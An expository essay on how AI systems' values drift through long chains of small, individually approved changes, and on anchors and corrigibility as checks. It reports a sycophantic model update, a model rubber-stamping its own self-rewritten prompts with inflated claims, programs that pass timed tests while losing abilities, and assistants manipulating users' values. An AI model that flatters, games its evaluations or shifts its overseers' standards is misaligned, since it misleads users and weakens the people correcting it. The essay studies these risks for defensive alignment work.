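Slippery slope arguments often borrow the form of the sorites. For example, someone might argue that if the forum allows a message at 60, it must allow one at 61, and eventually one at 90. Asgeirsson explains why such arguments fail if only tolerance connects the steps. Whichever solution to the paradox is correct, either tolerance is false, or the logic doesn't allow the chain, or we must accept absurd conclusions in both directions. A slippery slope argument can still succeed if there is evidence that one decision will cause the next. On the forum, such evidence might show that the feedback loop has a gain close to 1 and that the reviews have a constant fault.

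So 999 imperceptible differences don't make the thousandth version acceptable. The operators can compare it directly with the first, provided their own standard hasn't moved along with the assistant's. The first version hid 4,000 of every 10,000 messages, and the thousandth hides only four of those. The length of the chain doesn't make the last version unacceptable either, since equally small steps could bring an assistant from a mistaken line at 80 back to 60.

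The paradox doesn't invalidate cut-offs either. Asgeirsson retells an example by the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, in which the law requires prosecution "within a reasonable time" and, in a series of defendants, each has waited one day longer than the last. At some point in the series, a court must let one prosecution go ahead and dismiss the next, although a day makes no real difference. In *Vagueness in Law*, Endicott accepts that judges therefore can't always treat like cases alike. But he thinks they have a separate duty to settle disputes that the law leaves open, and that this duty is part of the rule of law. A fixed number of days wouldn't necessarily be less arbitrary, because it might not reflect the reasons for having a limit.

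According to Raffman's later theory, a cut-off can be arbitrary without being wrong, because a vague word has several equally permissible stopping places even in a fixed context. The forum may therefore suspend people for messages above 60, even though 59 or 61 would have served equally well, as long as it applies the same line to everyone. It can't defend a line at 95 this way, because no competent speaker would stop there. If the assistant's line drifts from 58 to 62, it may stay within the permissible range, but members who post identical messages in different months will be treated differently for no reason.

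## Long chains of small changes, each approved

The forum's operators can catch a long drift by comparing the assistant's latest version with its first, but only if they still judge by the standard they started with. Moderators who read the forum every day may gradually adopt the assistant's idea of disrespect, in which case they judge each new version by the values of the version before it. They may then approve each small change in a drift that they would have rejected if it had come all at once.

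The mistake lies in an argument that sounds reasonable:

1. The original moderators approve of the second version.
2. At every later stage, the moderators of the time approve of the next version.
3. Therefore, the original moderators would approve of the last version.

Unlike the sorites argument, this one isn't valid, so both premises can be true and the conclusion false. Write A(i, j) for the claim that a judge with the values of version i approves of version j. If the assistant changes 40 times, the premises give A(0, 1), A(1, 2) and so on up to A(39, 40). The conclusion, A(0, 40), doesn't follow, because each of these claims is about a different judge and approval isn't transitive. Similarly, you may trust a friend who trusts a cousin who trusts a business partner, and still have good reason not to trust the partner.

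The conclusion would follow if all the judges ranked the versions in the same order. Each version would then rank at least as high as the one before it, so the last would rank at least as high as the first.

### Forty steps of half a point

Suppose the assistant's line moves from 60 to 80 over 40 retrainings, half a point at a time. The moderators' own line always matches the assistant's current one, and they approve any new version within one point of it, so they approve all 40 changes. Moderators whose line was still at 60 would object that the last version leaves up everything between 60 and 80, which is a fifth of all messages if severity is evenly spread. Asking the later moderators to judge the first version wouldn't help, because by their standard it was 20 points too strict.

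The operators could use a numerical limit instead. If they limit each step to a change of 1 point, all 40 steps pass. If they limit the total change from the original to 2 points, the line reaches 62 after four steps, and the fifth step fails.

When each step is equally likely to go up or down,

typical distance from the start = step size × √(number of steps).

| Direction of the steps | Size of each step | Typical distance after 40 steps | Within 1 point per step? |
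|---|---|---|---|
| Always up | 0.5 | 20 | Yes |
| Up or down at random | 0.5 | 3 | Yes |
| Up or down at random | 3 | 19 | No |

The limit per step rejects only the last row, even though steady half-point steps take the line slightly further than random steps six times as large. A steady bias therefore matters more than step size. Over enough steps, even a weak bias moves the line further than chance does. If 60% of half-point steps go up and 40% go down, the bias moves the line by 4 points on average over 40 steps, which is about as far as chance moves it. After 400 steps, the bias has moved it by 40 points, while chance typically adds or subtracts about 10.

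A limit on the total distance doesn't distinguish bias from chance either. Random half-point steps would break the 2-point limit after 25 steps on average. To check for bias, the operators can record the direction of each step. If up and down were equally likely, ten steps in a row would go the same way only about once in 500 times.

### Gandhi and the pills

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander describes someone who knowingly changes his own values. Gandhi is offered a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer. He refuses because he is a pacifist and doesn't want anyone to die. He accepts the same amount to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to kill, since he would still be very unlikely to hurt anybody and could give the money to charity. He is then offered another million to take a second such pill.

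Suppose the original Gandhi is willing to take five pills, which leave him with 95% of his pacifism. The 95% Gandhi then decides about the sixth pill. He cares slightly less about pacifism and wouldn't mind going down to 90%. If every Gandhi accepts a successor five points less pacifist than himself, the process ends with a murderer, even though each choice was reasonable by the values of the Gandhi who made it.

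Gandhi could avoid this by refusing the first pill, but then he would give up a million dollars to prevent a change that hardly matters. Alexander suggests choosing a stopping point in advance, which he calls a Schelling fence. A Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is an arbitrary point that people treat as special, so they can expect one another to stop there. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. He could also give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he ever takes a sixth. The friend is safer because an oath relies on the 95% Gandhi, who would prefer a fence at 90%, whereas the friend hasn't taken any pills.

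An arbitrary fence can hold because the alternative is no fence. Alexander gives the example of planning to stop playing a computer game at midnight. When midnight comes, ten more minutes always seem better than stopping. But if he can move the limit to 12:10, he can also move it to 12:20, so his real choice is between stopping at midnight and probably playing all night. Midnight is easier to defend than 11:55 because it is a round number, though it is no better for his sleep.

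According to Alexander, a slope is slippery when a policy also affects people's willingness or ability to oppose later policies. The forum's assistant meets this condition if the messages it leaves up change the moderators who will judge the next version. The operators could decide at the start that moving the line more than two points from 60 requires a vote of the members.

### When the judge stays the same

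A chain of approved steps can go wrong even if nobody's values change. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagines a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. He gets $10,000 each time he turns it up one setting, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings, so going up by one always looks like a good bargain. At 1,000 he is in such pain that he would return all $10 million to have the device switched off.

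He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on, but he also prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. Many theorists would call these circular preferences irrational. Quinn thinks they are natural for someone in this position, and rejects the rule that a rational person always takes whichever available option he prefers. In Quinn's view, the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though the next setting will look better when he gets there. His plan remains binding if, when he made it, he correctly anticipated everything he would face later, including his wish to go on.

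We can also question whether each step is a good bargain. Some steps must make the pain worse by amounts he can't detect, because if each setting felt exactly the same as the next, setting 0 would feel the same as setting 1,000. He would pay more than $10 million to escape the pain at the top, so the average step does more harm than the $10,000 he receives for it can make up for.

Suppose the pain is as bad for him as losing $20 times the square of the setting, which comes to $20 million at the top. He would do best to stop at 250, where he has $2.5 million and the pain is as bad as losing half that. He can't find this point by comparing neighbouring settings. He would have to compare the pain at each setting with no pain at all. Like Gandhi, he needs a reference point at the start of the chain. Gandhi needs one because his values change along the way. The self-torturer's values stay the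 same, but he needs one because he can't feel the difference a single step makes.

A precise, unchanging test can also fail if it covers only part of what matters. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Self-Improvement Problem* by constructing a chain of programs. In a version with 40 tasks, the first program completes every task correctly but too slowly for the test, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task for it to count, but makes another task fail.

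| Updates | Score on the timed test | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 |

An automatic gate that accepts every update with a higher score would accept all 20, even though the program would lose half its abilities. Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional longer test, which would reveal the loss. They prove that such a chain is possible but don't show that it is common. They also don't establish how fast the loss could grow if whatever proposes the updates adapted to the schedule of longer tests. On the forum, a monthly review based on complaints might approve changes whose main harm appears only after a year, when members have left.

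The same paper proves a stronger result about single updates. No fully automatic gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else, for all possible programs. For any such gate, there is a program that runs the gate on itself and then behaves badly if the gate approves it and well if the gate rejects it. The chain of 20 updates doesn't need a program like this, so blocking programs that exploit the gate wouldn't prevent it. The theorem doesn't apply to gates that consult a person.

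### What pushes a slope

Even when a series of small steps has no clear stopping point, people won't necessarily keep going to the end. In *Which slopes are slippery?*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (1995) separates two objections to taking the first step. People who make the "arbitrary result" argument object that any stopping place on the slope would be arbitrary, while those who make the "horrible result" argument object to what lies at the bottom. One of his examples is experiments on embryos left over from fertility treatment, which the law permits for a limited time. Opponents fear that the limit will be extended repeatedly until it allows experiments on developed embryos.

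Setting a limit at a fixed number of days is a good enough answer to the complaint about arbitrariness, for the same reasons that justify cut-offs for vague words in general. It addresses the fear of a horrible result only if nothing pushes legislators to keep extending the limit. Bernard Williams therefore thinks the central question is what people mean when they predict a "natural progression" from one step to the next.

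The law professor Eugene Volokh gives the most detailed answer in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He defines a slippery slope as any case where a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that others will later make one you oppose. This can happen even when the two decisions are clearly distinct, because the people who decide later may not care about the distinction. His main example is the fear that registering guns will lead to confiscating them.

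| Mechanism | Gun registration | The forum |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes change | People come to see owning a gun as a privilege that the government grants | Members take the assistant's line as a guide to what is acceptable |
| People ignore small changes | Registration seems too minor to oppose | Nobody reviews a change of half a point |
| The balance of power shifts | Fewer people buy guns, so fewer voters own one | Members who dislike rudeness leave |
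| The next step gets cheaper | The government knows which homes to search | Engineers can retrain the assistant at the press of a button |

Volokh finds only the last of these mechanisms fairly plausible in the case of guns, so a list of ways a slide could happen isn't evidence that one will. He expects attitudes to change most where people have no strong views, consider the question complex and trust the institution that made the first decision. Small changes escape attention because busy people defer to experts on minor matters, objectors risk looking like extremists, and journalists rarely cover the sixth or seventh step in a series. A legal rule can move from A to D through B and C even though no court would have made the whole jump.

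A shift in the balance of power can change a group's verdict without changing anyone's mind. In Volokh's invented example, half the voters own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80% to 20%. The other half support it by 75% to 25%. The ban fails, with 52.5% against it. If a milder law discourages people from buying guns and the share of owners falls to 40%, the ban passes with 53% in favor. On the forum, a lenient assistant might drive away the members who care most about courtesy. The remaining members could then approve an even more lenient version, although none had become more tolerant.

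*Living on a Slippery Slope*, by the philosopher Hugh LaFollette, points out that in a slippery slope argument, the only objection to the first step is that it will probably lead to something wrong. The argument is therefore only as strong as that probability. If each of five further steps has an independent 80% chance of following, the chance that all five follow is 33%. The chance is much higher if one mechanism drives all the steps, because whatever caused one will probably cause the next.

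Volokh observes that people may block a good decision because they worry about where it will lead, and that a firm limit on later changes can reassure them. For example, voters may be more willing to accept a small restriction on guns if a constitutional right rules out a ban. Similarly, a limit of two points could make it easier for the forum's operators to approve a useful change of half a point.

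### OpenAI's April 2025 update

Approval may not carry over from the parts of an update to the whole, just as it may not carry over from one version to the next. The April update to GPT-4o is a well-documented example. For a major update, OpenAI's engineers test many minor adjustments separately, then combine them in one model and evaluate it again. The April changes included new ways of using user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each "had looked beneficial individually", but the combined model was sycophantic.

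Nobody had explicitly asked the expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about the combined model's tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' doubts were enough to stop the launch, despite good results in its standard tests and user trials. It launched the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

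This case fits the argument about chains in several ways. If three changes each add one point of flattery and the limit is two points, each change passes on its own but the combination fails. The judge also wasn't fully independent, because OpenAI's user trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new model had just learned from the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to win people's approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval.

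Other parts don't fit, because this was one combined update rather than a long chain, and no series of judges shifted their standards along with the model. The expert testers noticed a difference, so their standards were still working. The failure happened because OpenAI wasn't tracking sycophancy when it decided what to release, and because it trusted the users' ratings over the testers' doubts. To show a chain, it would also have needed to measure sycophancy across its earlier updates.

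OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to treat personality and similar problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if user trials look good. It also said it would let more users test models and give direct feedback beforehand. More testers would help with rare problems, but if people like flattery at first, a larger trial would only confirm that they do.

### Measuring values from version to version

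Most research on changing values in AI models covers a few stages of training, so it gives little direct evidence about long chains. However, a study of language models' stances by Bhatia and colleagues shows how an anchor can work. They trained a small Llama 3 model on pairs of answers with clearly opposed values, using several training methods. One was PPO, a common reinforcement learning method that penalises the model for moving away from its state at the start of the stage. On immigration, PPO barely changed the probability of a supportive stance, whichever side the training data favoured. DPO, which learns directly from the pairs, raised this probability by 0.53 when the data favoured support, but moved the model only partway towards opposition when the data favoured opposition.

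The researchers attribute PPO's stability to its penalty, and the model did move further when they reduced the penalty. But the penalty only keeps a model close to where that stage of training began. If engineers start each round from the latest version and measure the penalty from there, they limit the size of each step but not the total distance. Over 40 rounds, the penalty would work like the forum's 1-point limit. To limit the total, engineers would have to keep measuring from the original model.

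The finding that stances mostly form early, while a model imitates example answers, may apply more widely. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 study of Google's Gemini, by Engels and others, that reports a similar pattern for safety. So in ordinary training, the biggest changes in a model's values may happen quickly, within a single stage. An operator who compared only finished versions could still see these changes, but wouldn't know which stage caused them.

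*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) studied a much longer chain in which a model approved each of its own changes. Stroganov gave six models from four companies tools to rewrite their own system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tested it in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared it was finished. Over 54 runs, two Claude models always stopped by themselves, usually within a few versions. GPT-4o stopped in only one of its nine runs. Most runs had a limit of 20 versions, but Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101, and the model still didn't stop.

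Across its nine runs, GPT-4o adopted 243 of the 252 prompts it drafted, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 rejected about 72% of its drafts. GPT-4o justified the 50th version in the long run by claiming a "remarkable evolution" in empathy and ethics, but it had mostly swapped adjectives and section labels, for example replacing "Enhanced" with "Unbounded". In its improvement runs, about 30% of the distinct words in a typical prompt were new at each step. Even so, Stroganov found that a core of stated values, including honesty, clarity and curiosity, persisted through more than 100 changes.

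A long chain of self-approved changes therefore doesn't have to move a system's stated values far from where they started. GPT-4o's changes look more like random steps than a steady push in one direction. But the result may not apply to retraining. Only the prompt changed in this experiment, while the model that wrote and judged it stayed the same, so its original training probably did much to limit the drift. Stroganov also cautions that the study measures what the prompts say, not what the models do.

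In a separate check on a sample of changes, Stroganov had a model answer the same question under the old prompt and the new one. Two judges, the same model with the old prompt and with no prompt, then chose the better answer without knowing which was which. Over 76 comparisons, the two judges had the same overall preference between old and new for every model, which suggests that the old prompt wasn't distorting the verdicts much. But both judges compared only neighbouring versions, so the check didn't show whether the model with its first prompt would approve of the last version. Stroganov could test that by asking the model with no prompt, or with its first one, to judge answers written under version 101.

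Some evidence suggests a steadier push when agents work towards a score. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), researchers gave coding agents different sets of written values, such as openness or conservation, and let some agents revise theirs every round. The gap between the highest and lowest average scores was three times as large with fixed values as with revisable ones. A preliminary reading found that the revised values were longer and more specific to the task.

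We would expect this if the task gradually reshaped the agents' values to fit it, but the evidence is indirect because the scores measure task performance, and agents with quite different values could score alike. A stronger test would give new agents either the first or the last value statements from the original agents and compare how the new agents behave on an unrelated task.

### Anchors and how they go stale

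An anchor lets today's judges apply an earlier standard. The simplest kind is a set of old cases with their original verdicts. Suppose the forum keeps 1,000 messages that moderators judged before the assistant began work, and tests every new version on them. A two-point shift in the assistant's line changes 20 verdicts if the messages are spread evenly over the whole scale, and 100 if they are spread evenly between 50 and 70, which makes the shift easier to see. But a set that covers only this range would miss a new mistake about sarcastic messages that the original moderators had placed at 20.

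Old cases become less useful as the forum's language changes, because they lack the new slang. They also stop being a fair test if engineers train on them or keep adjusting the assistant until it passes. A mismatch with the old verdicts may mean that members have changed. To check, operators can ask current members to judge the same messages without seeing the earlier verdicts.

| Assistant's verdicts on old messages | Members' verdicts on old messages | Likely explanation |
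|---|---|---|
| Same as before | Same as before | Neither has drifted on these cases |
| Changed | Same as before | The assistant has drifted |
| Same as before | Changed | The members have changed, and the anchor may be out of date |
| Both changed in the same way | Both changed in the same way | They have moved together |

An ordinary accuracy check misses the case in the last row, because the assistant still agrees with its members. The anchor shows that both have moved, but not whether the change is for the better.

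Operators can run saved earlier versions on messages that didn't exist when the anchor began. They could run the first version and the fortieth on the same messages and have people review those where the two versions give different results. They could also compare each version with the ones 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 versions earlier. If each version shifts half a point in the same direction, it will differ by four points from the version eight steps back. These comparisons need few resources even in a long chain, because doubling the chain's length adds only one comparison per version.

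Saved versions also become outdated. The first version may misread new expressions, and it will repeat its original mistakes. If it is a language model judging a more capable one, it may also miss errors that only the newer model could explain. Saved versions can also become unavailable. Stroganov had to leave Gemini-3 Pro out of the comparison of old and new prompts because its base model was no longer available. An operator who relies on another company's model needs a plan for this, such as storing many of the old model's judgments while it still runs.

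A cumulative limit is the easiest anchor to apply, but its usefulness depends on its starting point and how it measures distance. If the assistant started at 70 when the members' line was at 60, a two-point limit would stop it from correcting most of its error. A limit on a single number could also miss changes that offset each other, such as the assistant becoming stricter about swearing and more lenient about mockery while its overall line stayed at 60. The operators would therefore need separate limits for the kinds of messages they care about most.

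Replacing a stale anchor can allow gradual drift again. If the forum lets its line move two points a year and adopts the new line as its anchor each year, the line can move 20 points in ten years without breaking the rule. The operators can add new cases every year to cover new slang, but they should keep the original cases and keep reporting the total distance from the first version.

Sometimes the limit itself has to change. Quinn's condition for keeping to a plan suggests that the operators have a good reason to reconsider if they learn something they didn't anticipate, for instance that the original moderators had misunderstood a dialect. They have a much weaker reason if the present moderators feel comfortable with the present line, because the limit was there to guard against that. People outside the loop should also make the decision, as Gandhi's friend does. On the forum, these might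 be former members who haven't read it for a year.

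## When change in values is correction and when it is error

Suppose the operators test the assistant and the forum's members on the old messages and find that both have moved their line from 60 to 66. If the operators reset the assistant to 60, they may restore a mistake that members have outgrown, such as treating the bluntness of one dialect as contempt. If they leave it at 66, they may accept a change that the assistant caused by leaving rude messages up.

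If designers hold a system that learns values to today's values, it keeps today's mistakes. A system built this way in 1700 would probably have defended slavery. If the system instead follows people's values as they change, it may follow changes that it caused. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that it is unclear what it means to align a system with a person whose preferences change.

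### Preserving values or letting them drift

People who want to preserve values usually distinguish terminal values, which someone holds for their own sake, from instrumental values, which serve other ends. New facts should change instrumental values. A member who doesn't want anyone hurt should object to a phrase once she learns that it is a slur. But no fact about messages could show her that she was wrong to care about people's feelings. If that concern fades, something other than evidence has probably weakened it, and the result is worse by her present standards. She therefore has a reason to protect the concern while she still has it.

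The argument works best for an agent with a clear list of terminal values, and people don't have one. The same member may not know whether courtesy matters in itself or only because it prevents hurt. *Constructive Alignment* collects research suggesting that people have short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to their identity and broad values, and that these can conflict. Making a choice can also change what people want, especially if they were unsure beforehand. Designers who tried to preserve only terminal values could easily mistake a means for an end and preserve it too. Many people also value being able to change their minds about what matters, and preserving that value means letting their other values change.

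Others would let values drift. In their view, people's values depend on the conditions they live in. Wanting to keep one's present values may be little more than attachment to the familiar, while new values may reflect more experience and thought. Their best argument is that most of us would object if a racist group arranged its members' lives so that they never reconsidered their racism, so it is hard to justify doing the same for values we happen to like.

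But every value has causes, including the ones worth keeping, so knowing that a value has causes doesn't tell us whether to give it up. The argument from consistency is a good reason to let people reconsider their values, but it isn't a reason to welcome every change. Feedback loops create a further problem for this view, which treats values as adapting to conditions. On the forum, the assistant creates some of those conditions, so members who get used to a ruder forum have adapted to the assistant's error.

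### Judging a change by how it happened

A middle position is that a system should follow only legitimate changes in values, and should neither cause illegitimate ones nor block legitimate ones. "Legitimate" describes the procedure behind a change, roughly as it does in politics, so a legitimate change can still turn out badly, as an election can. One reason to judge the procedure is that a change is often wrong by the old values but right by the new ones, and neither set is a neutral standard. The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices such as becoming a parent, which may change someone's preferences so deeply that it is unclear whether to use the earlier or the later ones to judge if the choice was rational.

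The proposal has two criteria, both matters of degree: how far the person who changes determines the process, and how far that person can still slow, stop or redirect it. People can meet both even while acquiring a new value, which the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration. For example, someone who suspects there is more to opera than she can hear may keep going to performances until she loves it, and she can give up at any time.

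| Case | Did they determine the process? | Could they correct its course? |
|---|---|---|
| A member reads evidence that mockery drives newcomers away, and becomes stricter | Largely | Yes, by checking the evidence or reading the other side |
| A member stops minding insults after seeing them every day for a year | Hardly | Only if he notices the change |
| A society gives women the vote | Some people did, while others resisted or grew up with the result | Collectively, through debate and elections |

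The member who reads the evidence seems to be a clear case of legitimate change. She can't choose what convinces her, so "determining the process" has to mean controlling her inquiry rather than its conclusion. The criteria miss a kind of manipulation. If the assistant shows her ten sound studies and hides ten equally sound ones that disagree, she still chose to read and could have stopped. It would help to add the condition that she would still hold her new view after learning how the assistant selected the evidence.

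The criteria give the right answer for the member who gets used to insults only if "could" means what he could do in practice. He was free to leave the forum on any day of the year, but he had no reason to because he didn't notice that he was changing. Operators can therefore also use anchors to show members how their verdicts on old messages have moved, which gives members a chance to resist the change or accept it. Repetition doesn't in itself make the change illegitimate, since the opera-goer relies on it too. The difference is that she chose it in order to change.

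Criteria designed for one person fit a whole society badly. Many opponents of women's suffrage never changed their minds, and younger people who had grown up with the new voting law eventually outnumbered them. *Constructive Alignment* cites the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argues that societies' values change as new generations replace older ones. People didn't choose the upbringing that gave them the new values, but the same was true of the old ones. We could instead apply the criteria to institutions and ask whether people were free to argue, organise and repeal the law. The reform does well by that test. It also made later changes more legitimate, because it gave more people a say in them.

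Even so, legitimacy doesn't separate correction from error. A drug in the water supply that made everybody kinder would fail both criteria, even if everyone was glad of it afterwards. People who favour the criteria can accept this, since it may be worth missing some good changes to rule out much worse ones. But a society that became crueller through free debate and fair votes would meet both criteria, so a system still needs some other way to judge the results of a legitimate change.

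*Constructive Alignment* gives a longer list of conditions. It requires that people's values develop coherently, with their reflective endorsement, on sound evidence, within limits on manipulation, and in a way that leaves them able to act when the future is uncertain. The evidence condition would rule out the change caused by the assistant that hid ten studies. Reflective endorsement is a weaker test, because the member who no longer minds insults may sincerely approve of that change in himself.

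Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning a system with standards that suit its role and that everyone affected has negotiated, instead of with anyone's preferences. The forum's assistant would follow an agreed standard for moderators, and a change in members' ratings wouldn't automatically change that standard. This would slow the loop considerably. But members will sometimes need to renegotiate the standard, and by then the assistant may have influenced what they ask for.

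### When explicit values stop developing

A system can also block legitimate change without persuading anyone. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value collapse" for a process that can start when people make their values too explicit, for instance by turning them into scores. People tend to notice what they value, and with a score they know exactly what to look for and what they can ignore. Once they stop noticing what the score leaves out, they have fewer chances to discover that some of it mattered. A school that judges itself by its students' grades may gradually lose its ability to recognise curiosity, and then stop encouraging it.

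An explicit measure directs people's attention, so they mostly collect the kind of evidence that the measure already counts. A similar self-confirming error occurs when an assistant's moderators see only the messages it hides.

AI can make the problem worse by applying a measure too faithfully. Suppose a firm screens 500 job applications against a checklist. A human screener who strays from the checklist in 2% of cases gives the firm ten chances to discover a quality it hadn't thought to list, while a program that never strays gives it none. The firm gets applicants who fit the checklist better, but it learns less about what the checklist should include. If people used similar programs to choose their hobbies, friends and reading, they could lose many of the accidental experiences that now lead them to new values.

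Value collapse tends to happen, but it can be avoided. Scores are useful for comparing cases from very different settings, and a written principle is easier to criticise than an unspoken one. The professionals in Shankar and colleagues' study wrote down their criteria and kept revising them, apparently because they continued to read the outputs themselves. This suggests that writing values down is less dangerous than no longer looking at cases. The forum can keep a written definition of disrespect if its moderators also regularly read messages that the definition doesn't mention.

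### Can a learning loop correct itself?

So far, people have had to decide which changes to accept. Paul Christiano argues in *Corrigibility* (2017) that a corrigible system would help them, and that it wouldn't need to start with exactly the right values. He calls a system corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built it correctly, fix their mistakes, stay informed about what it does and remain in control. He claims that a roughly corrigible system tends to become more corrigible and closer to what people want. He describes this as a broad basin of attraction, meaning a wide range of starting points from which correction leads to the same end point.

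He contrasts this with a system that simply pursues its own values. If it has learned a distorted version of human values and helps to build its successor, it will want the successor to share the distortion. A corrigible system will want the successor to have the values that people actually hold, even if its own picture of them is inaccurate. The argument has three premises:

1. The system wants people to find its errors. Even a rough idea of what people prefer includes the fact that they would prefer the idea to become more accurate.
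2. It still recognises a correction as a correction. Christiano thinks a system needs only a crude model of people to predict that they want it to stop when they press the off button, and that they don't want it to mislead them.
3. Each round of correction removes more error than it adds.

If all three premises hold, the error shrinks until little remains. Christiano compares such a system to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble does no lasting harm, rather than along a balance beam. He argues directly for the first two premises but mostly implies the third, when he claims that a system will manage any gradual drift in its values unless the drift grows large enough to disrupt its corrigibility.

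That exception matters because the premises depend on each other, as a small extension of the earlier model of the loop shows. Suppose the assistant's line is e points above the correct one, which is 60. If it accepted every correction, each round would remove half the error. But the share it accepts falls steadily as its error grows, and reaches zero at an error of 40, where its line is at 100 and it considers nothing disrespectful. Then

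error removed per round = ½ × e × (1 − e ÷ 40).

| New error per round | Error settles at | Assistant recovers from any error below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 4 | 36 |
| 3.2 | 8 | 32 |
| 4.2 | 12 | 28 |
| More than 5 | 40, the top of the scale | No basin |

An assistant that starts 30 points off recovers if each round adds 3.2 points of new error, but gets steadily worse if each round adds 4.2. The range of starting errors from which it can recover shrinks gradually at first and then disappears, because corrections can never remove more than five points in a round. So a loop that has settled at a tolerable error of 12 could be close to losing its ability to correct itself, and no one could tell from its past record.

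Christiano describes his argument as "not at all formal". He grants that some small changes would push a system out of the basin, and says designers have to make such changes unlikely. He also excludes systems that accept correction only as a means to their own long-term goals. If those goals differ even slightly from people's, such a system may come to treat the people correcting it as opponents.

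### Objections to the basin

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that a system will keep recognising corrections as it becomes more capable. In Christiano's account of the objection, a system may seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then behave in extreme and unforeseen ways once it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the same principle. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons, rather than being a rule it could re-examine. He concedes that a system that has to learn corrigibility could fail in unfamiliar situations, and that corrigibility alone doesn't protect against such failures.

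*The limits of corrigibility* questions whether corrections are as easy to recognise as the off button suggests. It argues that, outside a few simple examples, a strongly corrigible system already has to work out what people value, and that this becomes more important as its decisions become more powerful and longer-lasting. Manipulation is one example. If a system could persuade people of almost anything through a pleasant conversation, it would have to know which kinds of influence they accept before it could tell whether their next correction was really theirs.

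People could ask the system what it is trying to achieve in the conversation, and object if it answers "to make you believe this". This should expose influence that an honest system intends. It wouldn't expose influence that training selected because it earned good ratings, since the system may have no such aim to report.

*Legitimate Deliberation* (2025) builds legitimacy into the system's view of its own future. It starts with an assistant that trusts its later self completely:

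present belief = expected future belief.

Such an assistant acts on corrections before they arrive. If it expects people to say on Wednesday that it should have shut down on Tuesday, it shuts down on Tuesday. But if it can manipulate people into approving of something, it will also treat that future approval as a good reason to do it now. The proposed remedy is to trust future beliefs only to the extent that they come from legitimate feedback. Suppose the forum's assistant expects members' line to rise from 60 to 75 over the next year, 5 points because they will learn about a dialect and 10 because they will get used to the assistant's leniency. It should move its own line to 65, counting only the 5 points that come from learning.

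The remedy requires the assistant to separate the two causes, a difficulty operators also face. *Legitimate Deliberation* also warns that a system that missed only a few forms of manipulation could still do catastrophic harm. A basin exists only if being nearly right about legitimacy is safe, which nobody has shown.

In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), Wei Dai suggests that the people who correct an AI system may themselves have a distorted version of their own values. They may give too much weight to a current ideology, avoid arguments against their beliefs, admire moral certainty or choose advisers who agree with them. They may also make innocent mistakes about new experiences that AI makes possible. A perfectly corrigible system would accept their corrections, and each round could then add more error than it removed. The people in charge may also not want to discover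 their own errors, which casts doubt on the premise that errors come to light.

Dai assumes that people can be wrong about their own values. He concludes that a corrigible system is safe only if there is also a broad basin around people's true values, so that people and the system together can recover from a distorted start. But if that basin exists, it should also help systems that try to learn human values directly, so it is no longer a reason to prefer corrigible ones.

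One reply to Dai's post is that the basin may be wide in some directions and narrow in others. People are less likely to be wrong about broad principles of good reasoning than about particular values, and they can test those principles by seeing which ones prove useful. A process that carefully applied them to its own reasoning might remove mistakes faster than it introduced them. Dai doubts that people will be careful enough. He estimated, generously by his own account, that three full-time researchers were studying how people reason about such questions, or their preferences about their own preferences, in connection with AI.

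Another participant suggests that corrigibility at least reduces the risk of lock-in, whereas a system that learns values directly might settle permanently on its best guess. The reply is that people with bad habits of reflection can also lock in their mistakes through a corrigible system. With a system that learns values directly, they could at least inspect what it had learned about those habits, and might be alarmed enough to try to change them.

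In *Requirements for a basin of attraction to alignment*, Dearnaley sets out what such a basin would require. The system must be willing to change its own standard for choosing actions, and must stay willing after many changes. It can't use its current standard to decide whether to replace that standard, because a standard judged by itself will always come out best. The changes must aim at what people want, which the system has to care about from the start. Finally, the changes must make net progress without taking the system out of the basin. This takes considerable ability as well as good intentions, since Dearnaley regards working out human values as a large scientific research project.

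These conditions make Christiano's premises more demanding, but Dearnaley is optimistic about meeting them. He argues that a capable system that already roughly shares people's aims could realize on its own that it needs to learn their values better. It wouldn't need to know the final standard, as long as it could tell which of two nearby standards was better. This helps with the worry that there may be no single correct answer, though it assumes that "better" keeps its meaning as the standards change.

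That assumption fails if human values are changing too. Advanced AI could make them much easier to change, through tailored persuasion, drugs, genetic engineering or brain implants. A system might then satisfy all three premises, removing more error than it added in every round, while the values it was learning drifted. People might endorse each change after careful thought, yet end up with values that the people at the start would have rejected entirely.

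If such changes have no overall direction, they are unlikely to reverse by chance. A random walk on a grid with one or two dimensions is certain to return to its starting point eventually, but with three dimensions it has only a 34% chance of returning, and with four about 19%. Human values can vary in far more than four ways. A steady pull towards an anchor would limit the drift. With random steps of one point and no pull, the typical distance from the start after 100 rounds is 10 points. If each round also undoes a tenth of the distance, the typical distance levels off at about 2.3 points. But the same pull would also undo a tenth of any real improvement every round. Designers might therefore anchor only a few general features, such as people's ability to reconsider, and leave the rest free to change.

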